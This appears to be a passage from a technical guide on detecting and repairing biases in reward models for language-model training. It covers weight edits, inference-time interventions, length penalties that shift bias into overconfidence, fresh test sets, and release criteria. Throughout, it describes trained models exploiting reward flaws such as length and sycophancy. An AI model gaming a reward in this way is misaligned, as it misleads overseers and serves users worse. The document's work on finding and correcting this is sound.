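Separating comparisons are the best default repair for confounding because they let the judges determine both the sign and the size of the weight. The other repairs rely more on the team's own view of what the weight should be.

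Retraining against a known bias can achieve little. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the best result among the methods compared.

Correcting a bias too strongly can produce the opposite error. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training on the scores of a frozen critic, a model that rates answers, which favoured short ones. As the length correction increased from none to the full estimated bias, the change in reply length over training went from −35% to −4%, +13% and +34%. Full correction was therefore about as bad as no correction. A team should try several strengths and choose between them with trial runs.

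### Editing a trained reward model

BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changes only the reward head. It learns to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy from natural differences between replies and from controlled rewrites. For each attribute it computes C, the covariance between the activations and the attribute's measured strength, and moves the head's weight vector w away from that direction:

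w_new = w − λ (wᵀC / CᵀC) C

λ sets the strength of the edit, and the full formula also has a small constant in the denominator. The method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount. On a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how much the reward depends on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top few. This step needs no preference labels, and using 100 examples gave the same choice as using the full dataset in 89% of trials.

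| Average accuracy of five reward models | Original | Retrained baseline | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Human choices that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain in the middle row is large, but it only brings the models up to chance. The edits also helped in training. When Qwen3-4B trained on one original reward model, its average reply grew from 274 to 331 words, but with the edited version it grew only to 285. Judged quality rose slightly more with the edited version, from 4.24 to 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for the original. With a Llama policy, quality was the same either way, but sycophancy was lower with the edit.

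Because the ranking uses no labels, it can't distinguish justified dependences from unjustified ones. If confident replies in a new dataset are more accurate, BiasReducer may still reduce the reward for confidence. Choosing new edits for each dataset also changes the reward from the one the team approved.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a way to reduce a reward model's biases during scoring, without changing its weights. The method finds neurons whose activations correlate with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, then replaces those activations with their median values. This affects under 2% of neurons. The goal is to score replies as if they had the same style.

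The direct effects were small. On the hard pairs of *RM-Bench*, where the wrong reply is more elaborate, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another. An older method, which estimates the effect of length and subtracts it, largely replaced the second model's preference for elaborate replies with a preference for plain ones. The model's accuracy rose to 80.1% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the correct reply was more elaborate.

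Training language models on labels from the edited reward models raised their win rate on a length-adjusted benchmark by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four settings. A plain length penalty raised that rate more but lowered the unadjusted win rate every time. Shinoda and colleagues warn that the editing method depends on a small validation set and may overfit it. Teams can therefore use it as a mild correction for style, but not to fix a reward model that fails on content.

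### Corrections that create another error

A repair can fix the flaw it targets and still make the trained model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty. They used four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
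|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, but factual accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a team that relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty was probably the cause. Expressing doubt makes a reply longer, and reward models tend to score confident replies higher, so removing the doubt from a reply both shortens it and raises its reward.

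Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably detect such a substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. They keep the test set, reward and correction the same and vary only the starting language model. Depending on the model, the correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, but every test score is unchanged.

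A simple case shows why. Suppose a team removes a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation of length and trains with a KL penalty of strength 0.5. If attributes are normally distributed in the starting model's replies, the correction changes average confidence by

−(0.4 / 0.5) × ρ = −0.8ρ standard deviations

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in those replies. If shorter replies tend to be more confident, with ρ = −0.5, confidence rises by 0.4 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, it doesn't change. The fixed test set contains neither model's replies and gives the same result for both.

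A team can check whether a repair has moved a bias to another attribute by running best-of-n selection or a short training run with both the old and the corrected reward, and measuring other attributes as well as the target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting models with different origins. None of the 30 published repair efforts they surveyed reported enough to rule out such a shift. Even a full report can miss a bias that has moved to an attribute nobody measured.

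### Fresh tests after each repair

Once a team has used a set of pairs to choose or tune a repair, that set no longer gives independent evidence of how well the repair works. Suppose ten repairs all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the team scores each on 300 pairs. If their sampling errors are independent, the best will score about 92.7% by luck.

Once someone has read the failures in a batch and acted on them, the batch becomes development data, so the team should test each repaired model on a different unseen batch. New pairs should use new prompts and preferably come from a different writer or language model, because a reward model trained on GPT-4o's rewrites may have learned to recognise patterns typical of GPT-4o. The old pairs are still useful for checking that a repair hasn't broken something that used to work.

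A new version needs the same treatment, though not always a full trial. When Jev's developer released an update, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their offline items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of items in each dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. They still require a trial run with the new version, and they repeat every stage if they switch to a different judge.

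### What developers have published

Developers have published more about monitoring during training and investigating afterwards than about approving a reward model beforehand. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a reason for this, reporting that offline measures against length bias often failed once reinforcement learning began. The developer had tried varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's design. It now watches for replies that get longer without getting better, and recalibrates the reward model when it finds them.

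Updating the reward during training can limit the damage from a flaw in it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), inspecting a readable reward suggested that longer replies would score higher. Training on the frozen reward raised average length from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while training with a reward that kept updating raised it only from 553 to 648. But every update produces a reward that nobody has approved, so the team needs quick checks it can repeat during the run.

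*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of 147 environments, repeated every one to three days during training. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team reconstructed the work that earned the score and checked what it did. A team with a learned reward could check the highest-scoring replies the same way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data.

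OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far a small error can spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same problem. This comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, so by itself it can't show that the words caused the higher scores. But use of the word was also concentrated among users of that personality, who received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

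The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose in training with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, and some of the model's outputs later became training data. Correcting a reward doesn't fix the models or data it has already shaped. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also had the habit.

### When an error should block release

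The decision depends on how much harm the error could do and how far training will shift the model's replies because of it. The KL divergence D between the trained and starting models puts a rough upper limit on that shift. If an attribute is normally distributed in the starting model's replies, training can move its average by at most √(2D) standard deviations. A divergence of 1.8, about what best-of-16 selection can produce, allows a shift of 1.9 standard deviations. A divergence of 100 allows 14, so an error that hardly matters in best-of-16 selection can dominate a long training run.

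| Worst plausible result of the error | Best-of-n selection | Short training, strong KL penalty | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, such as a dangerous drug dose | Block | Block | Block |
| Users misled or poorly served | Release only if selected replies are no worse than ordinary ones | Release only if a full-length trial shows no worsening | Block until repaired |
| An annoying habit of style | Release | Release and monitor | Repair, or stop at the divergence reached in the trial |

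An untested attribute belongs in the row for the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A team that can't test medical prompts should not use the reward model on them or count the missing result as a pass. An exchange rate outside its range should block release even if every sign is right, unless the people who set the range agree to change it and record why.

Approval should cover the total reward that training will use. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that the relative weighting of reward signals shapes the final behaviour. Two signals can each have sensible weights and still produce an absurd exchange rate when added together.
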